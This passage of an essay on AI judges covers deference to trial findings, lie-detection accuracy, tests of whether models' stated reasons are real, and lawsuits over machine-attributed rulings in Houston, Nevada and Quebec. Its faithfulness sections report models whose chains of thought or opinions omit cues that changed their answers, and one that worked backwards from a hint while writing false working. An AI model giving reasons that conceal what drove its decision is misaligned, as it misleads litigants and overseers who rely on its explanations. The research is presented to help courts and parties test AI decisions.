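| Question the salesman about his email | No | No |
| Write a finding | Yes | Yes |
| Answer publicly for the finding | No | No |

Paar would accept some of this. Paar says software can already search thousands of documents for possible inconsistencies but can't judge whether a story is plausible in the real world. In this trial, however, the strongest evidence is the delivery note, and it takes little life experience to see that the salesman can't have handed over a manual that arrived three weeks later. But he might have had a second copy in the showroom, and somebody would have to ask him.

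### Why appeals courts defer to the trial judge

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 52(a)(6) protects findings of fact on appeal. An appellate court may set aside a finding only if it is "clearly erroneous", and must give "due regard" to the trial court's opportunity to judge the witnesses' credibility.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985) explains why. Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, applied to be the city's recreation director. A committee of four men and one woman chose a 24-year-old man instead, and she sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day bench trial, the judge found for her, partly because he believed she was the only applicant the committee had seriously asked how a spouse felt about the job.

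The committee's one woman, Auddie Boone, supported this in her testimony, but she also recalled remarking to the successful candidate that his new bride wouldn't mind. The trial judge took the remark as a joke. The appeals court, working from the transcript, took it as proof that at least one man had faced the same question, and reversed the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. It couldn't tell from the transcript whether he had understood the remark correctly, but it thought Boone's tone of voice might have settled the matter.

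Demeanour was only one of the Court's reasons for deference. It also reasoned that trial judges get better at finding facts by doing it often, and that a second full examination would take considerable resources and probably add little accuracy. The parties had already worked to persuade one judge, and the Court thought it "too much" to make them persuade three more. For these reasons it said that deference extends even to findings based entirely on documents, though Justice Blackmun declined to endorse that part.

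A judge can't protect a bad finding just by calling it a judgment of credibility, since documents may contradict the witness or the story may be implausible on its face. But if both witnesses are coherent and plausible and no outside evidence contradicts the one she believes, her choice "can virtually never be clear error". The oven trial would be such a case without the email and the delivery note. "I believed him" would be a reason, but it would give the bakery's lawyer almost nothing to answer. A party is therefore least able to contest the part of a human judge's decision that depends most on private impressions.

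An appeals court would have less reason to defer to an AI judge that decided from a transcript, because the court would have the same material. The argument that a second review takes too many resources would also weaken if another system could reread the record using few of them. The loser might then get a fuller review of the facts than *Anderson* allows, if courts were willing to give one.

### What demeanour is worth

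In *Georgia Casualty & Surety Company v. Dorothy Marie Knott*, a federal appeals court was "in some doubt" about one finding. It listed what the trial judge had seen but it had not, including the witnesses' directness or hesitation, their certainty or doubt, and their reaction to attempts to discredit them. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people can detect lies from signs like these.

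Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or aids. These people were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that individual scores clustered near the average, that the best scores were no higher than luck would produce among so many people, and that experience made no difference.

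Suppose the judge initially thinks the salesman is as likely to be lying as not, and his manner then strikes her as dishonest. At these rates, 47% of liars would give her that impression, but so would 39% of honest people, so the probability that he is lying rises from 50% to 0.47/(0.47 + 0.39), or about 55%. Comparing two witnesses hardly helps. If exactly one of them is lying, and she judges each separately and tosses a coin when both give her the same impression, she picks the liar only 54% of the time. By contrast, a document three times as likely to exist if the owner is telling the truth would raise the probability that the owner is truthful from 50% to 75%.

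The errors may not be random either. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combined 153 samples to study what makes people seem deceptive, found a correlation of 0.59 between seeming incompetent and seeming to lie. A witness who muddles her dates may therefore seem dishonest as well as incompetent.

Most of these experiments used students making short statements, without cross-examination or a file of documents to check them against. A trial judge has more to go on, though much of the extra information is content rather than demeanour. Accuracy also varies little between the settings researchers have tried. And the bakery's owner and the salesman may both be sincere, with one of them misremembering, in which case skill at detecting lies would not help.

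The research largely doesn't bear on the use of demeanour to work out what a speaker meant. In *Anderson*, tone of voice mattered because it could show what Boone meant, and nobody had to decide whether she was lying. People may be quite good at hearing that a remark is a joke, even if they are poor at spotting liars. A bare transcript would lose the tone of voice, so an AI judge that only read transcripts would be at a real disadvantage in such a case.

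### AI systems at the same task

AI systems that watch or listen have not done better than people at detecting lies. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, judged whether people were lying. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university news report on the research, describes one study in which the model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. If half the speakers were lying, that is about 53% accuracy. A court that relied on a model with those error rates would disbelieve about four out of five honest witnesses.

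Specialised systems have little realistic data to learn from. In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that a dataset of courtroom testimony used in this field has just 121 clips of 56 people, and they warn that small datasets often lead models to learn spurious patterns. *SVC 2026* (2026), which describes a competition between such systems, notes that models trained on laboratory recordings often fail outside the laboratory.

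Software that analyses only words looks more accurate, but that accuracy may not carry over to testimony. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) combined results for 3,653 models and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, well above what people manage unaided. If this held for testimony, the transcript would be a better guide to lying than the witness's face. However, researchers had tested only 24% of the models on new data, and about two-fifths of the reports used fake reviews, which are not given under oath or tested by cross-examination. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) reports that accuracy tends to be low when people give opinions about friends, whether those statements are judged from text or video.

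Even an accurate system of this kind would make it hard for the losing party to respond. The owner's lawyer can dispute the delivery note if the court relies on it, but can say little in reply if the court disbelieves the owner because her sentences resemble those of liars. Huang and colleagues try to fix this by making their system list cues from the video and audio, and then its reasoning, before it gives a verdict. However, it learns to write these reports from examples that other AI models drafted and people corrected. The examples teach it what a sensible explanation looks like, which may not be how anyone actually detects a lie.

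### What a human judge still offers

People detect lies barely better than chance despite their human experience, which gives little support to Paar's claim that reading people requires such experience. The best remaining reason to have a person hear witnesses is that a judge can ask follow-up questions. The judge learned about the missing copy of the email only because she asked, and no analysis of the finished record could have revealed it.

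This counts against an AI judge that receives a transcript, but not necessarily against one that takes part in the hearing. Paar says such a system would have to compare each answer with the file as the witness testifies, notice contradictions, and change its line of questioning. Paar concedes that AI seems structurally capable of this and objects only that it wouldn't truly understand the answers. Researchers could separately test whether its questions are any good by having human judges and AI systems question actors who know the true story. Recorded testimony, which Volokh proposed for testing fact-finding, wouldn't work here because the witnesses couldn't respond to new questions.

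Paar's argument about responsibility for the finding doesn't depend on whether judges are more accurate than AI. Paar says judges administer justice in the name of the state, and insists that whoever decides a case must also justify the decision. This also counts against AI-assisted decisions if software assesses the witnesses and a judge merely signs. The argument would be stronger if judges often had to answer for believing the wrong person, but under *Anderson* they seldom do. Still, a named judge must state publicly whom she believed, after sitting a few metres from the person she disbelieved.

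The owner may also want somebody to see her. Chen and colleagues' surveys suggested, but did not establish, that people value a hearing more when a human conducts it. Paar's emphasis on shared experience is more convincing here, because the owner may want a judge who knows what it is like to be disbelieved, whether or not this makes the judge more accurate. But if she is nervous or testifying in her second language, a judge who sees her may think her less competent than a man who talks to customers for a living. She might do better before a judge who only reads what she said.

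## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

The losing party in a bench trial gets a written decision and has to work out whether to appeal. If a language model wrote the decision, the stated reasons may not reflect what produced the result. Researchers can measure how often this happens for some influences on some models.

### Planting a cue

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the standard test. The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue added, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the change. The experimenter then checks whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before answering, mentions the professor. The experimenter leaves out answers that the cue didn't change, because the reasoning need not mention a note that made no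 difference.

Something similar could happen in the oven case. Suppose an email among the exhibits includes a sentence saying that the bakery's owner went bankrupt eight years ago, which has no bearing on what the salesman promised. The AI judge finds for the seller and explains that the order form contains the whole agreement and doesn't mention the oven running all week. If someone deletes that sentence from the email, the AI judge finds for the bakery and explains that the salesman's words became part of the bargain. Either opinion could look reasonable on appeal, and the owner would see only the one that went against her.

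### How often models mention the cue

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran the test on two models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation shouldn't reassure a litigant.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of cue, which changed 10,276 answers. The models mentioned the cue in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for a DeepSeek model released in December 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study but 39% in Anthropic's, so comparing the newer model's 90% with Anthropic's figure would probably overstate progress. Young attributes the difference in R1's scores to more explicit cues, a broader definition of a mention, and possible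 updates to the model. Classifying the same answers differently raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models within a study than for estimating how often an AI judge would mislead a litigant.

The rate also depended on the cue. Models mentioned an illicitly obtained answer key 79% of the time, a professor's opinion 54% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer 36% of the time. So if a court asks an AI judge to reconsider a tentative ruling, the earlier ruling might influence the new one without appearing in the stated reasons.

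The most worrying result for litigants is that the cue was mentioned much less often in the final answer, which in a court would be the opinion, than in the chain of thought before it. A keyword search found the cue in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Final answers to multiple-choice questions can be short, so a full opinion might disclose more. Still, the bakery's lawyer should ask for the chain of thought as well as the opinion.

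Models seem to disclose a fact's influence less often when the fact comes from a document, and a fact about a party would usually be somewhere in the exhibits. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's leanings, for example that the user was a liberal or a conservative. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a retrieved document, and either as an explicit summary or as raw material such as emails. When an answer followed the user's leanings, all 15 models were less likely to say they had tailored it if the information came from a document. They were also less likely to say so if they had to infer the leanings from raw material. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and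 documents for seven models and widened it for four.

These were mostly questions of opinion, and a model may have good reason to consider a user's preferences, so the rates don't apply to courts. But models disclosed the least when given raw documents like the bankruptcy email.

### Evidence in favour of the explanations

An explanation can omit one influence and still describe others correctly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, say a faithful explanation must include the factors that mattered to the result and how they led to it, but need not list every internal calculation. They argue that current explanations often fail this standard, but also cite a warning that cue tests can overstate the problem.

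In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps to predict its decisions in similar cases. For instance, one model might decide whether a patient has heart disease. Another model then predicts the first model's decision about a similar patient, with and without seeing its explanation. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones. This suggests that the explanations are not pure invention.

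However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanation cited a neutral rule, but the sex of the victims affected the result, much as the order form and the bankruptcy do in the oven case.

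When models predicted people's incomes, their misleading explanations had more to do with education and occupation than with race, sex or age, so the results don't mean that models usually hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting complicated criteria into words, but a litigant given such an explanation would still be misled.

### Tests on legal decisions

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) changed the law in a question but kept the facts the same. In one experiment, six models read confidentiality agreements and were asked whether each contained a particular obligation, then whether the same agreement contained a different one. In 12 cases the correct answers differed, so a model that understood the agreement should have changed its answer every time. The models changed their answers only 50% to 67% of the time, although 70% to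 100% of their explanations named the obligation they had been asked about.

These figures could come from simple inaccuracy, rather than from models naming the obligation and then ignoring it. The models answered 58% to 77% of the contract questions correctly. Suppose a model is right with probability *a* on each of the two questions, independently. Its answers differ if it gets both right or both wrong, which happens with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². For these models, that is between 51% and 64%, close to what the researchers observed. The experiment may mainly show that small models read contracts badly, and a court would probably buy a much larger one.

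In another experiment, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the excerpt unchanged. This changed the models' choice of legal holding at most 22% of the time. They acknowledge that the surrounding text may have been enough to answer the question. A competent lawyer's answer shouldn't depend on the name of a case either.

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) changed one fact at a time in Chinese criminal cases, such as the defendant's sex or whether the trial was broadcast, and found inconsistency and bias across 16 models. It measured the sentences the models imposed, not their explanations. Neither study added an irrelevant fact about a party to a civil case and then checked whether the opinion mentioned it, which is the test the bakery's owner would most want.

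### What looking inside a model can show

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Barez and colleagues describe a successful example in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation ending in 4, but the researchers traced its internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

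The owner would want evidence like this because it shows both that the stated reasoning was false and what caused the answer. But the problem was short and the researchers knew which hint to look for, whereas a trial file may contain thousands of facts.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three interpretability tools on ordinary model behaviour. An AI investigator read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

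Similar tools had worked better in earlier experiments, where researchers deliberately trained a hidden habit into a model. Such a habit often shows up inside the model as something unrelated to the prompt. The bankruptcy would be harder to spot because it is in the case file, which is part of the prompt.

Other researchers are looking for the internal signals that correspond to legally significant facts (*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, 2026). Finding such a signal would show that the model had represented the fact, but not that the fact decided the case. For now, a litigant would learn more by changing the case file and checking whether the model's decision changes.

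### Hidden influences on human judges

Human judges may not do much better. *Silicon Formalism* remarks that judges do not always, and perhaps do not usually, give their real reasons in their opinions. Language models learn partly from those opinions, so they may be learning to imitate stated reasons that were not the real ones.

In 2001, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported an experiment in which 167 American magistrate judges had to set damages, without a jury, for a man who lost the use of his legs after a badly maintained delivery truck hit him. Some judges, chosen at random, first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. Given the injuries, the motion was hopeless and should not have affected the damages. But the judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average,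 29% less than the $1,249,000 the others awarded. Psychologists call this pull towards a recently seen number anchoring.

That experiment shows an irrelevant influence but doesn't test whether judges would disclose it. Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes appeal comes closer to testing this, because the judges wrote reasons and only one mentioned the defendant's attitude. If sympathy did sway them, which is uncertain, several left out something that influenced the result, though they may well have been unaware of its effect.

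The best-known study of this kind is disputed. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random, since prisoners without lawyers, who usually did worse, tended to come last in a session. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that judges could produce much of the pattern just by not starting long cases before a break. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) still includes fatigue among the irrelevant influences on human judgment. That is plausible, but the meal-break study is poor evidence of how large the effect of fatigue is.

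Nobody can make a judge forget about the bankruptcy and try the case again. Experiments can show that a fact influences judges as a group, but the owner can't use them to show that it decided her case. But she has other protections. Her lawyer can ask what is troubling the judge, and a judge with a stake in the result must step aside. An appeals court can reverse the judge's decision, and a disciplinary body can act on serious misconduct.

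These protections work best when the improper influence leaves evidence. If the judge thinks a little less of bankrupt people without realising it, she has nothing to disclose, and a careful opinion will probably be upheld on appeal. An appeals court could reverse an AI judge too, and the parties could ask for a different model. But a human judge risks discipline and public embarrassment, which gives her a personal reason to guard against her own prejudices that software lacks. The nearest equivalent may be the supplier's fear of losing its contract with the court.

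### Rerunning the oven case

Karvonen and colleagues give a simple example of the rerun method. In 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short program did. When the researchers renamed two of the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

The bakery's lawyer could do the same with the bankruptcy. Suppose she gets these results:

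| Version of the file | Runs | Seller wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100 | 80 |
| Sentence about the bankruptcy deleted | 100 | 50 |
| Sentence about the oven's colour deleted | 100 | 78 |

The last row is a control, because trivial changes can also affect the result. In one experiment by Sadhu and colleagues, rewording a question without changing its meaning changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts. Here, deleting the sentence about the colour makes almost no difference, while deleting the mention of the bankruptcy lowers the seller's win rate by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 17 to 43), so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

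The test can't prove that the bankruptcy decided the run that produced the official judgment. But if the seller wins 80 times with the sentence and would have won 50 times without it, then at least 30 of the owner's 80 losses depended on it. She would then have a good argument for a new decision with the sentence removed, which she could hardly build against a human judge.

To find out whether the stated reasons are faithful, the lawyer would also search the 80 opinions against her client for mentions of the bankruptcy. If only three mention it, most of the opinions that depended on the bankruptcy left it out.

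A lawyer could mislead the court by testing many irrelevant facts to see whether they affect a model's decision. If she tested 40 at the usual 5% significance level, about two would appear to matter by chance alone. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for unmentioned biases in hiring, loan and admission decisions, corrects for the number of facts tested. A court could require the same correction, or require the lawyer to name the fact before testing it.

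*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tests whether a legal AI system changes its reasoning when a relevant fact changes, as well as whether it ignores irrelevant changes. Deleting the delivery note, which contradicts the salesman's story about the manual, should weaken the bakery's case. If the deletion made no difference, the AI judge might be ignoring some of the bakery's best evidence.

The lawyer could run these tests without access to the model's internal numbers. She would need the exact version of the model, its settings, the court's instructions, the file as the software received it, anything the software looked up, and permission to run the model a few hundred times. The court would have to keep that version available, since companies withdraw old models, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro. Whether she has a legal right to any of this depends on where she sues.

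The cost needn't be high. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each investigation, though their prompts were much shorter than a trial file. Suppose the oven file is 200,000 tokens long and each opinion, including the chain of thought, is 10,000. At the paper's quoted prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, one run would cost $1.25 and the 300 runs in the table would cost $375, which is affordable in a dispute over $40,000. Volokh worried about parties using the same access to rehearse their arguments, so the court could allow reruns only after the decision.

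### Reasons that did not cause the result

An AI judge's opinions may be worth having even if they are unfaithful to its actual reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations, but when asked for its method, it described the one taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. That account was false, but it gave a sound justification of the answer that anyone could check.

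The bakery's lawyer can check legal reasons in a similar way, by looking at whether the opinion describes the order form accurately, whether the precedents exist, and whether the conclusion follows. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, say that every step of a judgment must be justifiable so that the public, and the parties through the appeals courts, can scrutinise it. They can do this without knowing what caused the result.

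The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in 1995 that giving a reason also commits a decision-maker beyond the case at hand. If the court rules against the bakery because spoken promises can't add to a complete order form, it should rule the same way when the next buyer is a hotel chain that has never gone bankrupt, or explain the difference. So even an opinion that conceals a prejudice gives later litigants something to rely on. But a language model has no record of its earlier cases unless someone supplies them, so the court would have to include the model's past opinions in each new file.

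Abiri also cites research in which people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can understand. But they might accept a misleading explanation just as readily.

A close case differs from arithmetic because a competent writer could produce a sound opinion for either the bakery or the seller, whereas 36 and 59 have only one sum. Checking the opinion's logic therefore can't show why the AI judge chose that side, so faithfulness matters most in close cases. A rerun is also most informative in these cases, because an irrelevant fact is unlikely to change the result of a one-sided case.

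A true reason can still leave out what the losing party needs to know. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that was ineligible for public housing both because its assets were too high and because it owned a suitable home. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced them and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. Across 20 models, in cases where several reasons could apply, 37% of the explanations that fully covered at least one correct reason had this flaw.

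The bakery's owner could have the same problem if the opinion relies only on the order form but the AI judge would also have blamed her for not cleaning the oven. She might win her appeal about the order form, then lose over the cleaning back in the trial court. Human judges cause this problem too when they decide a case on one ground and leave the others open, often to save time. Asking for every applicable rule improved the explanations of all the open-weight models that had room to improve. A court could instruct an AI judge to rule on every disputed point, which would add little to the cost of the opinion.

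## Lawsuits over decisions attributed to machines in Houston, Nevada and Quebec

Rerunning a case might expose a hidden influence on an AI judge, but this requires the software, its settings and the file it received. A losing party may have none of these, and may not even know that a machine took part. Courts have dealt with several complaints about decisions attributed to machines, and the outcomes depended a good deal on what the complainants could find out.

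### Scores that Houston's teachers could not recompute

The first case predates language models. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district graded teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved. The company SAS calculated the teachers' scores with a program named EVAAS. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the program compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five ratings.

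Suppose a teacher's students improved by three points less than average. If the standard error is 1.51, her result is −1.99 and she gets the second-lowest rating. If it is 1.49, her result is −2.01 and she gets the lowest.

She could lose her job over the difference. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract, and aimed to remove at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It removed 20% to 25% of them in each of the next few years. The district said it never dismissed anyone on the scores alone, but the judge, Stephen Smith, found evidence that it had.

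A teacher could read a general description of the method and see which students the program had linked to her, but she couldn't get the test scores of all the other students in the comparison. Neither she nor the district could get the equations or the code, which SAS treated as trade secrets, and the district didn't check the scores it received. The teachers' expert had much more access than a teacher would and still couldn't reproduce the scores. Even if a teacher found a mistake, the district wouldn't promptly correct it. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everybody else's score.

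Under Texas law, these teachers did have a right to be heard by humans if they faced dismissal. They could bring a representative to a hearing, cross-examine witnesses, present evidence and argue before the school board. Smith thought these rights were of little use against a score the teachers couldn't check. He wrote that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard the score the district used to identify bad teachers. A human who can be persuaded therefore doesn't help much if the decisive evidence comes from a machine and nobody can challenge it.

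Smith used as precedent a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. The appeals court overturned the dismissals even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director. Smith thought the teachers' argument was in one respect stronger, because nobody outside SAS could verify an EVAAS score, while a second laboratory can retest a urine sample if someone keeps it.

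The district objected that due process didn't entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but concluded that the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". A public employer may not dismiss people because of a score they cannot check, even though the company that produces the score may keep its formula secret.

The teachers won only a narrow victory. Smith allowed their procedural claim to proceed to trial, but he did not rule that the district had violated the Constitution. He rejected their other claims, including one that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. One of their own experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools". The surviving claim was about whether a teacher could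 check that the program had calculated her score correctly, and a correctly calculated score could still be a bad measure of teaching.

The Houston case settled before trial, so nobody decided how much disclosure would have been enough. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district agreed to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for dismissal and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The national teachers' union, AFT, writes in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the ban applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge her score.

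A state court that used an AI judge would also have to respect due process, so a litigant could make the teachers' argument there. (A private arbitrator is mostly outside these constitutional limits.) The argument doesn't transfer perfectly, because an EVAAS score could be wrong simply by differing from what SAS's formula gives with the correct data, and a language model's verdict has no such figure to compare it with. But rerunning a language model on an altered file exposes no trade secrets, so a court that accepted Smith's reasoning might order reruns without requiring disclosure of the code.

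### A Nevada judge accused of leaving a ruling to AI

Houston's use of software was undisputed, but the losing party in the Nevada case only suspected that software was involved. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in his divorce, filed five motions. Judge Mari Parlade denied them together as frivolous because they lacked the phrase "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES", which the local rules required.

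Phillips said the phrase was there, but not in capitals. He inferred that an AI system had searched for the phrase in capitals and that Parlade hadn't checked the result. He sued her in federal court, alleging that she had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence" and so denied him a fair tribunal.

This is weak evidence. A clerk skimming the motions could have missed the phrase, or the judge could have read the rule strictly. Even if software was at fault, it may not have been AI. A case-sensitive word search would miss the phrase in lower case, while a language model would usually recognise it. Berman remarks in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* that no fact in the federal decision supports the allegation.

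On 12 August 2026, federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit without deciding whether the allegation was true. Judges are immune from suits over judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones. The exceptions are acts that aren't judicial and acts in the clear absence of jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a judge who delegates the whole decision hasn't performed a judicial act and has no power to delegate it.

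Navarro considered the kind of act, not how Parlade had carried it out. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute was about a case before Parlade, and nobody alleged that the events happened outside her chambers. Phillips also cited no authority showing that Parlade lacked jurisdiction.

Paar, who thinks that reasons can justify a judicial decision only if somebody actually made that decision, would presumably find this unsatisfying. But Navarro had to decide only whether Phillips could sue the judge. Immunity would probably also protect a judge who decided a case by tossing a coin, but that wouldn't imply approval of coin-tossing. The case did not settle whether a judge may leave a ruling to AI or whether such a ruling would be valid.

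It was a poor test case anyway. The magistrate judge who recommended dismissal noted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) that this was at least Phillips's tenth federal suit over alleged misconduct related to state courts, and that none had succeeded. That record doesn't make his allegation false, but even a more credible litigant with better evidence would face the same immunity.

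Immunity is meant to send unhappy litigants to an appeals court. Phillips could have shown that court his motions and pointed to the phrase, without having to prove anything about AI. If the rule doesn't require capitals, the ruling was wrong whether a person or an AI produced it.

### The Quebec award and its missing authorities

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* because it found that the arbitrator had delegated his decision-making to AI. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, this was the first publicly reported annulment of an arbitration award over AI-generated reasoning.

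Osman, a residential care company, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for beds it had kept available before its first client arrived. The authority refused in 2021. The agreement covering such disputes required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days, but Osman's trade association sent the notice almost three years later. The parties chose Michel Jeanniot from a list of ten arbitrators. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim as too late.

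Osman and the association then looked up the authorities Jeanniot cited in his award. Nobody could find an article he attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand. The reference numbers he gave for three court decisions belonged to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that an arbitration award he cited didn't exist, and a real decision with a similar number concerned a deadline set by statute, not by contract. Jeanniot gave no other authorities for his own reasoning. The other citations in the award were in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

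Osman first argued that the 90-day deadline unlawfully shortened the three years Quebec law allows for such a claim. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this. Courts can't correct an arbitrator's legal errors, and in any case Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice clause in a construction contract. So the award's result was quite possibly right.

He annulled it anyway, because Quebec law lets a court set aside an award if the arbitrator didn't follow the applicable procedure. The health authority pointed out that using AI isn't on the statutory list of grounds. Sheehan replied that the parties' agreed procedure implicitly rules out delegation, for several reasons:

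- People who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that arbitrator.
- Writing the reasons is part of deciding. A judge sometimes discovers that a first impression was wrong only by trying to justify it.
- An arbitrator must keep deliberations secret, so that the award reflects nobody else's opinion.
- People will lose confidence in arbitration if someone other than the arbitrator writes the award.

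A breach of procedure suffices only if it is serious enough to undermine the integrity of the process, and the court must consider how far it affected the award. Sheehan thought this breach was serious because the false authorities were central to the reasoning. A party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made Jeanniot reconsider.

The inference from false citations to a delegated decision is weak, though Sheehan called it inevitable. Mayer Brown reports that Jeanniot told *Global Arbitration Review* he had written the award from his own assessment of the case, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, and hadn't checked them. If that is true, a human decided the case and the software added false citations afterwards. The award would still be defective, because it cited authorities as reasons for a result he had reached without them.

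Also, proper research probably would not have changed his mind. He would probably have found the Court of Appeal's decision on notice clauses, which supported his result. But he might also have found reasons for doubt, because one party said that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently. Osman won a new arbitrator, who may also dismiss the claim as late.

### What the Quebec court would allow

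Sheehan didn't forbid AI. He compared it to the research assistants and clerks that decision-makers already use, and noted that lawyers use language models to summarise and sort documents, transcribe recordings, improve wording and do research. An award might stand if the arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a minor issue, and a few wrong references wouldn't necessarily invalidate it.

It is hard to say how much of the drafting an arbitrator may leave to AI. Sheehan wrote that the chosen arbitrator must draft the decision without delegating the task to third parties, but that using AI as a drafting tool doesn't automatically invalidate an award. An arbitrator might reach a conclusion, dictate the main reasons, have a model write them up, and check every line. By the clerk analogy, this should be acceptable because the arbitrator keeps control of the reasoning. But the arbitrator would skip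 some of the writing that Sheehan considered a test of first impressions.

He was clearly right to warn about invented citations. But he also described computer programs as unsuitable for discretionary decisions because they follow "programmed logic designed to produce a predetermined result". That description fits older software better than it fits the language models that Posner and Saran tested.

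Courts elsewhere may follow the ruling. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec ground for annulment closely resembles provisions in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, and in a model law that many countries have used. Mayer Brown expects that a French court could annul an award if AI in effect decided the case, because French law requires arbitrators to be natural persons. In England, the challenger would also have to show substantial injustice and would probably fail if the false citations had not affected the result, so Osman might well have lost under that test.

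### Two federal orders withdrawn in 2025

*Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, describes two American federal judges whose staff's use of AI was also exposed by false statements. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order in July 2025 that named parties who weren't in the case and misquoted the state law he was pausing. After the state's lawyers complained, he replaced the order with a corrected, backdated version and called the errors "clerical". In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities case after the defendants' lawyers found that it contained invented quotations and gave the opposite of some cases' actual outcomes.

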